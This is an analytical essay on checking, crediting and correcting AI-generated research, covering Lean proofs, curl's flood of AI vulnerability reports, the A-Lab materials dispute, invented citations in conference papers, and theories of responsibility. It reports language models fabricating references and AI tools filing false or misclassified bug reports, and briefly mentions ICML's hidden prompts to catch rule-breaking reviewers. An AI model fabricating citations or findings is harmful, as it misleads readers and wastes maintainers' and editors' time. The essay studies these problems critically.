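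Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Participants took a memory test on a set of words and then practiced some of them. They seemed to have remembered the words they later practiced better than the others. Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 people, and a leading journal published the paper after four reviewers and two editors had read it. Three other researchers then repeated the work in three labs and found no such effect. The journal rejected their paper because it did not publish direct replications, successful or not.

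Researchers who repeat an experiment can expect little reward. A successful replication isn't new, and after a failed one they have to convince editors that they didn't simply miss a real effect. Romero cites estimates that fewer than 1% of published findings in the social sciences are direct replications. In replication attempts, only about 39% of psychology findings held up, and the biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce just 11% of 53 landmark papers in cancer research. Other scientists had cited the findings that failed to replicate about as often as those that held up.

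Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, argued that scientists would have a reason to rush even if journals published negative results and nobody manipulated statistics. In Heesen's model, a scientist decides in advance how likely a result must be to hold up before publishing it. Call this probability *p*. A higher *p* takes longer, so the number of studies the scientist finishes per year, λ(*p*), falls as *p* rises. Reviewers accept a correct result with probability β and an erroneous one with probability α. If these publications earn credit of $c_a$ and $c_e$, the scientist's expected credit per year is

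$C(p) = \lambda(p)\,[\,\beta p\,c_a + \alpha(1-p)\,c_e\,]$

The formula for value to society has the same form, with values in place of credits. Heesen assumes that correct results earn credit in proportion to their value, but that errors are worth less to society than to the scientists who make them, since a false finding can mislead people and still attract citations. So a scientist who wants credit never aims for a higher *p* than is best for society, and in all but a few special cases aims for a lower one. Some errors are worth tolerating even for society, because perfect work would take forever.

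The mismatch disappears if reviewers never accept an error (α = 0). Heesen thought this was too much to ask. But Lean comes close for one kind of error, because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. If the model is right, authors who must supply Lean proofs have no reason to rush the logic, although they can still rush the explanation and the search for earlier work.

### How long an author would check

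An example with invented numbers shows how competition shortens checking. Suppose an author has a result with a 60% chance of being correct. After *t* weeks of finding and fixing mistakes, that chance is $1-0.4e^{-t/4}$. Rivals publish first at a constant weekly rate *r*, and a scooped author gets no credit. If a correct result earns one unit of credit and an error earns none, the author's expected credit is $e^{-rt}(1-0.4e^{-t/4})$. The table gives the checking time that maximizes expected credit in this case and in three variations.

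| Situation | Best checking time | Published results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Few rivals (*r* = 0.02) | 6.7 weeks | 93% |
| Few rivals, but half of all errors still earn full credit | 4.0 weeks | 85% |
| Many rivals (*r* = 0.2) | none | 60% |
| Many rivals, and a published error costs as much as a success earns | 2.4 weeks | 78% |
| Many rivals, and checking is four times as fast | 0.9 weeks | 83% |

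A week of checking would raise the author's chance of being right from 60% to 69%. But with many rivals, there is an 18% chance that someone else publishes during that week, so the author's expected credit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. The author therefore does better to publish immediately.

Real authors also care about being right for its own sake, so the zero is too pessimistic. But authors act on the competition they fear, and the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped. In this model, that would make them check less than their actual risk warrants.

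AI could raise or lower these numbers. It gives every author faster rivals, but it can also make checking faster, as in the last row. How much faster depends on the kind of result.

### What it costs to check a result

A good counterexample can take so little work to check that nobody needs a reward for doing it. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check it, a reader multiplies out the determinant, sees that it is constant, and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in July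 that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

A computer can do most of the work of checking a long proof written in Lean, though some proofs need a very large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of code. Anthropic asked the blogger to look at it. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. This was a real check, but it relied on a machine from the company whose work was being checked, and few mathematicians could have repeated it with their own equipment.

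Without Lean, an expert has to read the proof. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes First Proof, a project in which well-known mathematicians tested AI models in early 2026 on ten lemmas from their own research. Models solved "somewhere between 6 and 8" of them. The count is imprecise because nobody officially graded the answers, and the correct ones were mixed in with what Daniel Litt called "an enormous amount of garbage". Since even answers to ten lemmas chosen by experts went without official grading, hundreds of unsolicited proofs are unlikely to receive it.

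Other AI models can do some of the checking. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The models' objections often save Idrissi time, but their agreement doesn't prove the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. If one model overlooks a gap, others may well overlook it too.

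Laboratory claims are the hardest to check because someone usually has to repeat the work. Hill and Stein put the cost of solving one protein structure at $120,000, and an AI system that proposes a thousand new materials doesn't make any of them cheaper to produce. The gap between the cost of making a claim and the cost of checking it is therefore likely to be widest in the laboratory sciences, where Romero found the least reward for checking.

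### What Lean leaves for people to check

Readers can mistake which theorem Lean has checked, as the two disproofs of Erdős's conjecture showed, but some mismatches are easy to catch. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, $a^n+b^n$ is different from $c^n$. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no one could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake.

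Readers are more easily misled when the code proves a true theorem that isn't the one in the paper. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a Lean file next to a paper will naturally assume it covers the main theorem.

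Lean also doesn't compare a theorem with the literature. That mattered with the August papers, because readers had to find the earlier uses of the papers' ideas. Henry Cohn's main concern in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) is that a proof can pass every formal test without anyone learning much from it. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that hasty code leaves for whoever maintains it later.

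Cohn, whose 2003 method was the starting point for OpenAI's sphere-packing proof, argues that mathematics is about understanding, and that answers on their own are much less useful than outsiders think. People who lack understanding often ask the wrong question, so a correct answer may not help them. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the impact it should have had, because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully.

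Cohn writes that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. He calls this "math slop". People produce slop in their early drafts too, but they usually clean it up before publishing. When an AI writes the proof, someone else has to clean it up. Cohn says this work is unpleasant partly because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if the person polishing it ends up understanding it better than the discoverer did.

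Cohn goes too far when he says that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". People would have known from the Jacobian counterexample to stop trying to prove the conjecture, even if no one understood why it worked. His argument is stronger for long proofs that a conjecture is true, because mathematicians mostly expected that answer and wanted to learn the reason.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example of what a formal check can miss. He recalls a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state and prove. Lean could have confirmed the proof, but the hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

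### The classification of finite simple groups

The examples so far involved checking AI-generated work, but in October 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI to check human work on the classification of finite simple groups. These are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification is a complete list of them, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

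Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version about 43.1 million lines long. The agents found many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages.

The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom's system worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the argument, proving a new theorem that builds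 on work Solomon did in 1976.

The mistake had gone uncorrected for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, which is good evidence that refereeing misses errors. It also fits Romero's account, since anyone who spent years rereading the proof could expect little credit unless they found something. Mathematicians had still been right to rely on the classification, because they had many reasons to believe it besides the details of each article. They should be slower to trust an AI-generated proof that no one understands.

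Axiom's version still needs some human checking. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author thought the strongest evidence that they were correct was that Axiom's code proves the theorem at all. If the definition of one sporadic group had accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof. The proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries is still complete. A person would have to read the definitions to rule that out.

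Axiom did get attention for checking, but partly because it was the first to formalize the classification. A team that now spends a month reading those 5,600 lines will probably get much less attention.

### Who does the checking when submissions are cheap

In June, Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, said that AI can be very helpful, but that the benefit was "getting small compared to the huge mess around it." The Leiden Declaration calls for extra scrutiny of AI proofs because they can contain subtle errors. That is sensible, but it would give the same editors and referees more work.

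Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the software project curl, regularly publishes more detailed figures. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each.

By then, however, the bounty was attracting reports from people who had just asked a chatbot to find a flaw. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. One report, which he later showed to an audience, described a flaw in a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Submitting such a report took almost no effort and might earn a bounty, but Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to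 published curl CVE* that assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team.

According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the bounty, after paying over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack.

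The slop soon disappeared, but the work increased. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them were genuine vulnerabilities, a share that matched or exceeded the one before AI. The bounty had ended only weeks before the reports improved, and AI tools were getting better at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

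Stenberg now rejects the word "slop" for these reports, because they are usually accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues against some people's advice to ignore them, because ignoring a real flaw on the grounds that an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. His position is harder than a journal editor's, because an editor who returns a correct proof unread mainly harms its author.

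In late October, curl received about 10 new reports a day for several days. At three hours each, they would take 30 hours of work a day. The project responded by making reports of minor flaws public so that anyone could help assess them (Stenberg (2026), *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can read them too, but the project keeps the most serious reports private. More than 90% of submissions over the last few years were less serious than those. Contributors were also sending in code they did not seem to understand, so the project limited each person to two open proposals at a time (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026).

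The curl project had meanwhile joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software. On 5 November it received a single automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers found that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

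Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but 36 of those misclassified it as a vulnerability. Part of the mismatch arose because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the suggested fixes were nearly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved two weeks later. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

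Curl's experience suggests that more accurate AI will not by itself reduce maintainers' workload. A maintainer can dismiss an absurd report fairly quickly, but a plausible one needs careful study. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. Contrast Security sells security software and chose the 30-minute figure, but curl's maintainers report taking longer.

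The ratio may be similar in mathematics. In *Mathematicians need to act*, the blogger tasmin was most struck that the computation behind OpenAI's ten August results would have cost roughly $2,000. Contrast Security's figures imply a wage of about $72 an hour. At that rate, a mathematician's 40-hour week would cost about $2,900, more than the computation for all ten results, and a week is a short time to read even one of them.

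### Paying people to check

Giving formalizers credit is the easiest reform, and Axiom has already done it. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 people, separates four core contributors from the rest, and marks who contributed mathematics and who contributed engineering. It also provides a citation for other researchers to use. This credits people for directing the work, which is fair, but the most useful remaining job is to read the definitions. Axiom could list who has checked each one. That would give readers a little credit and a reason to be careful, since their names would be attached to any mistake they missed.

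*The Division of Replication Labor* (Romero 2022) points out that in the fields with the worst replication problems, nobody is explicitly responsible for confirming results or rewarded for it. Romero therefore wants to change the reward system so that confirming results becomes someone's job. There is some evidence that this would work. Hill and Stein studied structural-genomics groups whose funders did not ask them to race, and found that these groups did better work on important proteins than other researchers did.

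Paying referees a fee per report is simpler but could encourage them to rush, since a quick report earns as much as a careful one. Paying for time would be better, at least for long proofs. AI companies are the obvious source of money, since they create much of the work and gain from the announcements. But a referee whom a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticize it, so the company should pay into a fund that a journal or mathematical society controls.

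Prizes for refutation would also make publishing an error worse for its author. In the illustration, a penalty as large as the reward for success leads an author with many rivals to check for 2.4 weeks instead of not at all. The penalty works only if someone finds the error and other people hear about it. Heesen suggests making hiring and promotion committees more aware of refutations of a candidate's results, though he expects that spreading this knowledge widely would be hard.

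Curl's bounty was a prize for finding errors, and it worked well until false claims became easy to produce. The project paid only for genuine flaws, but its maintainers had to spend hours working out which reports were genuine. Prizes for refutations are therefore most promising where a refutation is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that allowing zero makes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem false, and someone who found an error in one of Axiom's definitions could submit a Lean proof that the definition includes a group it shouldn't. For a laboratory claim, a failed replication may show only that the second team made a mistake, so deciding whether to award the prize could take as much work as the experiment.

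A refundable deposit would help where checking is slow. Anyone who sent in a baseless report would lose it, while a genuine finder would get it back with the prize. Even a small deposit would have made mass submissions to curl expensive. A deposit would also put off some honest volunteers, particularly those with little money, so a project could waive it for people whose earlier reports had held up.

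## Who answers when an AI-generated result is wrong

Finding an error does little good unless someone corrects it. It can be unclear who should correct an AI-generated result, because the people who announced it may not have produced it or fully understand it. Three cases from 2023 to 2026 show who had to explain the mistake, how long the correction took, and who bore the consequences.

### Problems that other people had already solved

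The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Erdős posed and marks which are still open. In October 2025, Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

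Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks a problem as open when he personally knows of no paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he didn't know about (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Within a few days, Weil's post had disappeared and OpenAI staff who had amplified it had apologized.

Nobody suffered a formal penalty. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and embarrassment was the main consequence for Weil and OpenAI. The Decoder also criticized Sébastien Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". The mathematicians who had solved the problems lost credit only briefly, and may have gained some readers.

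The correction was fast because Bloom knew what his own labels meant and could reply in public. It is less clear that OpenAI learned to check for earlier work before announcing a result. Ten months later, the company had to reword its statement about the lack of earlier progress on the August problems.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix and heat powders and measure the products with X-rays. Software interprets the measurements, decides whether a synthesis has worked, and changes the recipe if it hasn't. A team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder described the system in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023. They reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

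Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" on X, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, saw his posts and offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. They and their co-authors published it in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 products, including two that the A-Lab team had obtained with human help, and concluded that none was new.

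The main problem was disorder. In a crystal that contains both sodium and potassium, the two kinds of atom can alternate in a regular pattern or be spread at random over the same positions. Chemists may count the ordered and disordered versions as different materials. The A-Lab's targets were all ordered, partly because ordered structures are much easier to compute. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. They argued that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known materials explain the measurements just as well.

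Ceder responded to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data. He wrote that a human could certainly analyze the samples better, but that the team's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defense of the A-Lab as an engineering project. But the team had also told readers that the materials were new, and having software do the analysis doesn't make that claim more accurate.

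The correction came in 2026, more than two years after publication. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that the team now reports 36 successes from 57 targets and counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes. The team also clarified that "new" meant new to the platform that made the predictions. So the paper stands, but its claim is much weaker than most readers thought. The correction doesn't refute the critics' conclusion that none of the materials was new to science.

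Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds and obtained three that met their stricter standard for a new compound. They came close to making the A-Lab team's mistake. Three of their samples turned out to be known compounds, and a 1974 paper had already listed the composition of a fourth. One of the known compounds was in the standard database of crystal structures, but the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, still labeled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab team had used to choose its targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues caught the problem themselves in a later literature search and reported it in their paper.

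The critics did much of the work of correcting the A-Lab paper, although they got a publication out of it. Other researchers may have relied on the original claims in the meantime, but nobody seems to have counted them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Ceder still runs the A-Lab and that it works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

### References to papers that don't exist

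Authors sometimes publish references that a language model invented. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 invented citations in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) suggests that they missed the citations because an invented reference may combine a plausible title, familiar authors and a working link. Such a reference passes unless someone checks that all of these belong to the same paper.

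GPTZero's list includes only confirmed cases of invented references, in about 1% of papers, so the true number is probably higher. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked bibliographies automatically, ignoring ordinary slips such as a wrong year, and found at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

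Several groups have measured the increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education, including the SIGCSE TS conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues.

| Publications | Source | Earlier count | Later count |
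|---|---|---|---|
| ACL conferences | *HalluCitation Matters* | 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) | 275 papers in 2025 (2.59%) |
| SIGCSE TS | *Testing Our Foundations* | 3 references in 2025 | 17 references in 2026 |
| Biomedical papers | *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* | 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023 | 1 paper in 277 in early 2026 |

Outsiders found the NeurIPS citations and published their findings in January 2026, after the conference. The organizers could have found many of them first. One large scan cost about four cents per paper, according to Russinovich and colleagues, so checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS would have cost a little over $200. ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check its submissions, according to Fortune (2026). GPTZero therefore profits from a problem it publicizes, but readers can look up the references on its list.

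Conferences now punish authors for invented references. ACL rejected affected papers without review in 2026, and their authors can resubmit only through the normal process. NeurIPS and ICLR treat invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. ICLR also warned that reviewers who post very poor reviews, including ones with invented references, could have their own submissions rejected.

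The harshest penalty comes from arXiv, a repository where many scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked what a language model wrote. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. 404 Media quotes his examples of clear evidence, which include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise its summary. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

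Authors who get caught suffer the direct consequences. Readers also lose time looking for papers that don't exist. None of these rules penalizes the companies whose models generated the fake references.

### Where theories predict that blame will land

Philosophers and social scientists have three well-known accounts of how responsibility goes wrong in complex systems. The oldest is *the problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996.

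Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. He started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior well enough. A machine that learns changes its behavior after its makers have finished building it, so at some point neither the maker nor the operator meets this condition. Blaming either would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

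Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the wrong people often get the blame in such cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the blame went to the pilots, who suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew for them.

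The many-hands account fits the A-Lab case best. The team took its targets from one database and cross-checked them against another, software identified the products, and *Nature*'s referees read the paper. Everyone could assume that someone else had checked that the compounds were new. Something similar may happen with a bibliography that several authors and reviewers have skimmed. The many-hands account explains less about the Erdős announcement, because although several people repeated the claim, anyone could see who had written the misleading post.

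A responsibility gap is hard to find in any of the three cases. GPT-5 searched well, but people misdescribed the results. Authors can't predict which references a model will invent, but they can know that models invent references and look each one up. The A-Lab case comes closest to a gap, since the team did not foresee how the software would misread the data. But Palgrave and Schoop found the errors by examining the results, so experts on the team could have looked for them before publishing. Matthias was thinking of machines that act directly on the world. In research, someone usually decides whether to publish, and that person has some control even over a result they could not have predicted.

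Authors can look up a reference in a minute or so, which gives them far more control than the pilots had. The penalties for invented references are therefore not a clear case of a moral crumple zone, even though they fall on authors and not on model developers. The description fits better when a co-author never saw the faulty bibliography. Under arXiv's rule, quoted in Research Information, each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however it was generated. This solves the problem of many hands by making everyone answerable, but it can punish people who did nothing careless. In the other two cases, the criticism fell mainly on a vice president and the heads of a laboratory, who had plenty of control.

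Three cases are too few to reject any of these theories. All three also became public, and a junior researcher who took the blame inside a company or laboratory might never appear in the news. The risk of junior researchers taking the blame will grow if journals require a human author for proofs that no human understands. A postdoctoral researcher who signs such a paper gives readers someone to contact, but may be unable to explain a mistake and may have had little say in how the proof was made.

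*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a similar problem in peer review. A reviewer may submit a model's objections to a paper without being able to evaluate or defend them. The reviewer is then formally responsible for a judgment that nobody stands behind. In 2026, ICML, another machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken its rules on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break those rules. Ye points out that detecting AI use does not show whether a reviewer understood and agreed with the criticism.

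### What "we take responsibility" commits a company to

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it took responsibility for the correctness of its ten proofs. Such a promise would cover only one of the three cases, the A-Lab's misidentified compounds. The solutions that GPT-5 found to Erdős's problems were apparently correct, and a paper with an invented reference can still contain a correct theorem. Lean can check a proof's logic, so OpenAI took responsibility for the part of its work that is least likely to be wrong.

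A more useful promise would also cover novelty, citations and the wording of announcements. It would tell readers who receives complaints, how soon to expect a reply, and what the company will do if a complaint is justified. Stephen Miller, for example, found no contact address on the sphere-packing paper. OpenAI's October procedures for revising and citing its papers are a step in this direction, although it would help to know how quickly the company acts on them.

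The company would also need to keep its records long enough. The A-Lab correction took more than two years. If a company deletes its agents' logs after one year, it won't be able to explain an error that someone finds in the third year.

### What accountability needs

Holding someone accountable for a result takes at least four things. Other people need a *named party* to approach. That party needs the *power to correct* the result and *access to the record* of how it was produced, without which it cannot explain the mistake. It must also face a *penalty that matters to it*, or it has little reason to act.

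| | University author | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named party | Yes, usually with an address | Yes, but often without a named person | A model name, which may cover several versions |
| Access to the record | Own notes and chats, but not the model's training data | Training data, logs and failed attempts, if it kept them | Whatever its users or developers give it; no reliable memory of where it learned an idea |
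| Power to correct | Can ask a journal to correct or retract the paper, but can't fix the model | Can correct the announcement, the paper and the model | Can draft a correction, but people decide whether to publish it |
| Penalty it will feel | Lost papers, jobs and standing | Embarrassment, lost customers and sometimes lawsuits | None that anyone has shown to work as a penalty |

The university author has the most to lose but often lacks the information to explain what happened. Andreas Thom, for example, had no way to check whether his chats had influenced OpenAI's model. A company has the information and the power to act on it, but the usual academic penalties barely affect it. A doctoral student banned from arXiv for a year could lose a job as a result, whereas OpenAI can publish on its own website.

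An AI system does badly on all four. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it after a mistake, which may prevent the next one, but this is more like repairing a faulty instrument than punishing an author. Naming the system is still useful because a reader who learns that a model often invents references can check its other output more carefully.

### Should liability follow authorship?

Legal liability is one way to put more pressure on companies. *Scientific Muse and Misuse* (Cohen Ganot, 2025) argues that whoever has the exclusive rights to a scientific paper should generally also be liable for misconduct in it. The argument is based on control. Copyright law treats someone as an author if that person made the creative choices, and then lets the author control how others use the work. In tort law, which covers compensation for harm, liability often depends on who was in a position to prevent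 the harm.

Cohen Ganot argues that an AI company could be a co-author when its model contributed substantially. Unlike an AI system, the company can be sued, and as a co-author it would share the liability. Researchers would answer for a model's predictions only when they had enough control over the model, and companies would have a reason to invest in research and make it easier to reproduce. Cohen Ganot adds that courts should cancel any contract that lets a company accept authorship but disclaim liability.

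The main example is MIT researchers' search for antibiotics against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. They trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, used it to screen 12 million others, and tested promising candidates in the laboratory. Cohen Ganot argues that the company behind the model should perhaps have been a co-author, because the researchers could not have made these predictions without the model and did not fully control it. This isn't a very good example, because by Cohen Ganot's own account the researchers had a great deal of control. They trained the model, investigated how it reached its predictions, and tested those predictions by experiment. The argument is stronger when someone asks a company's chatbot for a finished result.

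Cohen Ganot also says that no current guidelines prohibit a company from being an author, but ACM's authorship policy does prohibit it. Copyright is also an awkward basis for assigning responsibility in science because it protects the wording of a paper, not the theorem or material the paper describes. A company could give up its rights to the text and still get credit for the discovery.

The broader idea that a company should answer for what it controls is more convincing. It doesn't require making the company an author, since people can deserve blame for a result without deserving credit for it. In the case of invented references, authors control what they submit, and developers influence how often their models produce them. Both could reasonably be held partly responsible, though rarely through lawsuits. It is hard to see who could have sued over the Erdős announcement, or what damages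 a court would award for an hour spent looking for a paper that doesn't exist. Liability is more likely to matter when a wrong result injures someone, for instance through a drug.

Cohen Ganot's opening example also shows that blame can be badly misplaced. In 1986 the Nobel laureate David Baltimore published a paper with Thereza Imanishi-Kari and others, and a postdoctoral researcher later questioned Imanishi-Kari's data. Baltimore was never accused of misconduct but defended his co-author, and he resigned as president of Rockefeller University in 1991 after years of criticism. A federal appeals panel cleared Imanishi-Kari in 1996, after the dispute had seriously harmed both scientists, but Cohen Ganot treats the case as proven misconduct.

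### Making it safe to admit a mistake

Heavier liability could also make authors less willing to disclose their use of AI. They already risk losing credit when they disclose it, and disclosure could then give a court or an editor grounds to punish them.

Penalties can also discourage authors from reporting mistakes after publication. Suppose an author finds an invented reference in their posted paper, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will notice. If the penalty is a one-year ban either way, reporting the mistake brings a twelve-month ban, while staying silent brings an average of 1.2 months. A longer ban doesn't change this comparison, because it lengthens both in proportion. Reporting becomes the better choice only if the penalty for coming forward is less than a tenth of the penalty for getting caught.

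Ye proposes that institutions agree in advance on which uses of AI are acceptable, let people disclose their use of AI without immediate punishment, and set out how to challenge and fix work that AI has shaped. They would also identify the judgments that a person must be able to explain and defend, such as a reviewer's view of whether a paper is novel. Ye argues that this doesn't require a record of every prompt. That would make it less burdensome than full logging, and less like surveillance.

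Ye offers no evidence that these protections would work, and they could be abused. If authors can always fix a bibliography later, some will not check it first. In January 2026, computer scientists were already debating whether conferences should retract papers with invented references or let the authors correct them, according to *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog.

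A reasonable compromise would depend on who finds the mistake. Authors who report an invented reference themselves could publish a correction with no further penalty, unless it keeps happening. Authors who are caught could face ACL's approach for a single reference and arXiv's ban for repeated or extensive carelessness. Co-authors who can show they had no part in the bibliography could receive a lighter penalty. Companies could likewise face less criticism for an error they disclose promptly than for one that outsiders uncover. In each case, editors would need some way to tell who knew what and when.

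## Using attribution records to oversee AI systems

Editors can find out who made a mistake only if someone kept a record of who did what. The people who oversee AI systems, such as regulators, safety researchers and managers at AI companies, also need this record, because a published result is evidence of what an AI system can do only if they know which part the system produced.

### Credit as evidence of capability

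Giving an AI system too much credit makes it look more capable than it is. In October 2025, anyone who believed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems would have concluded that it could do original mathematics, but it had shown only that it could search the literature well. A manager who made that mistake might trust the system with work it couldn't do.

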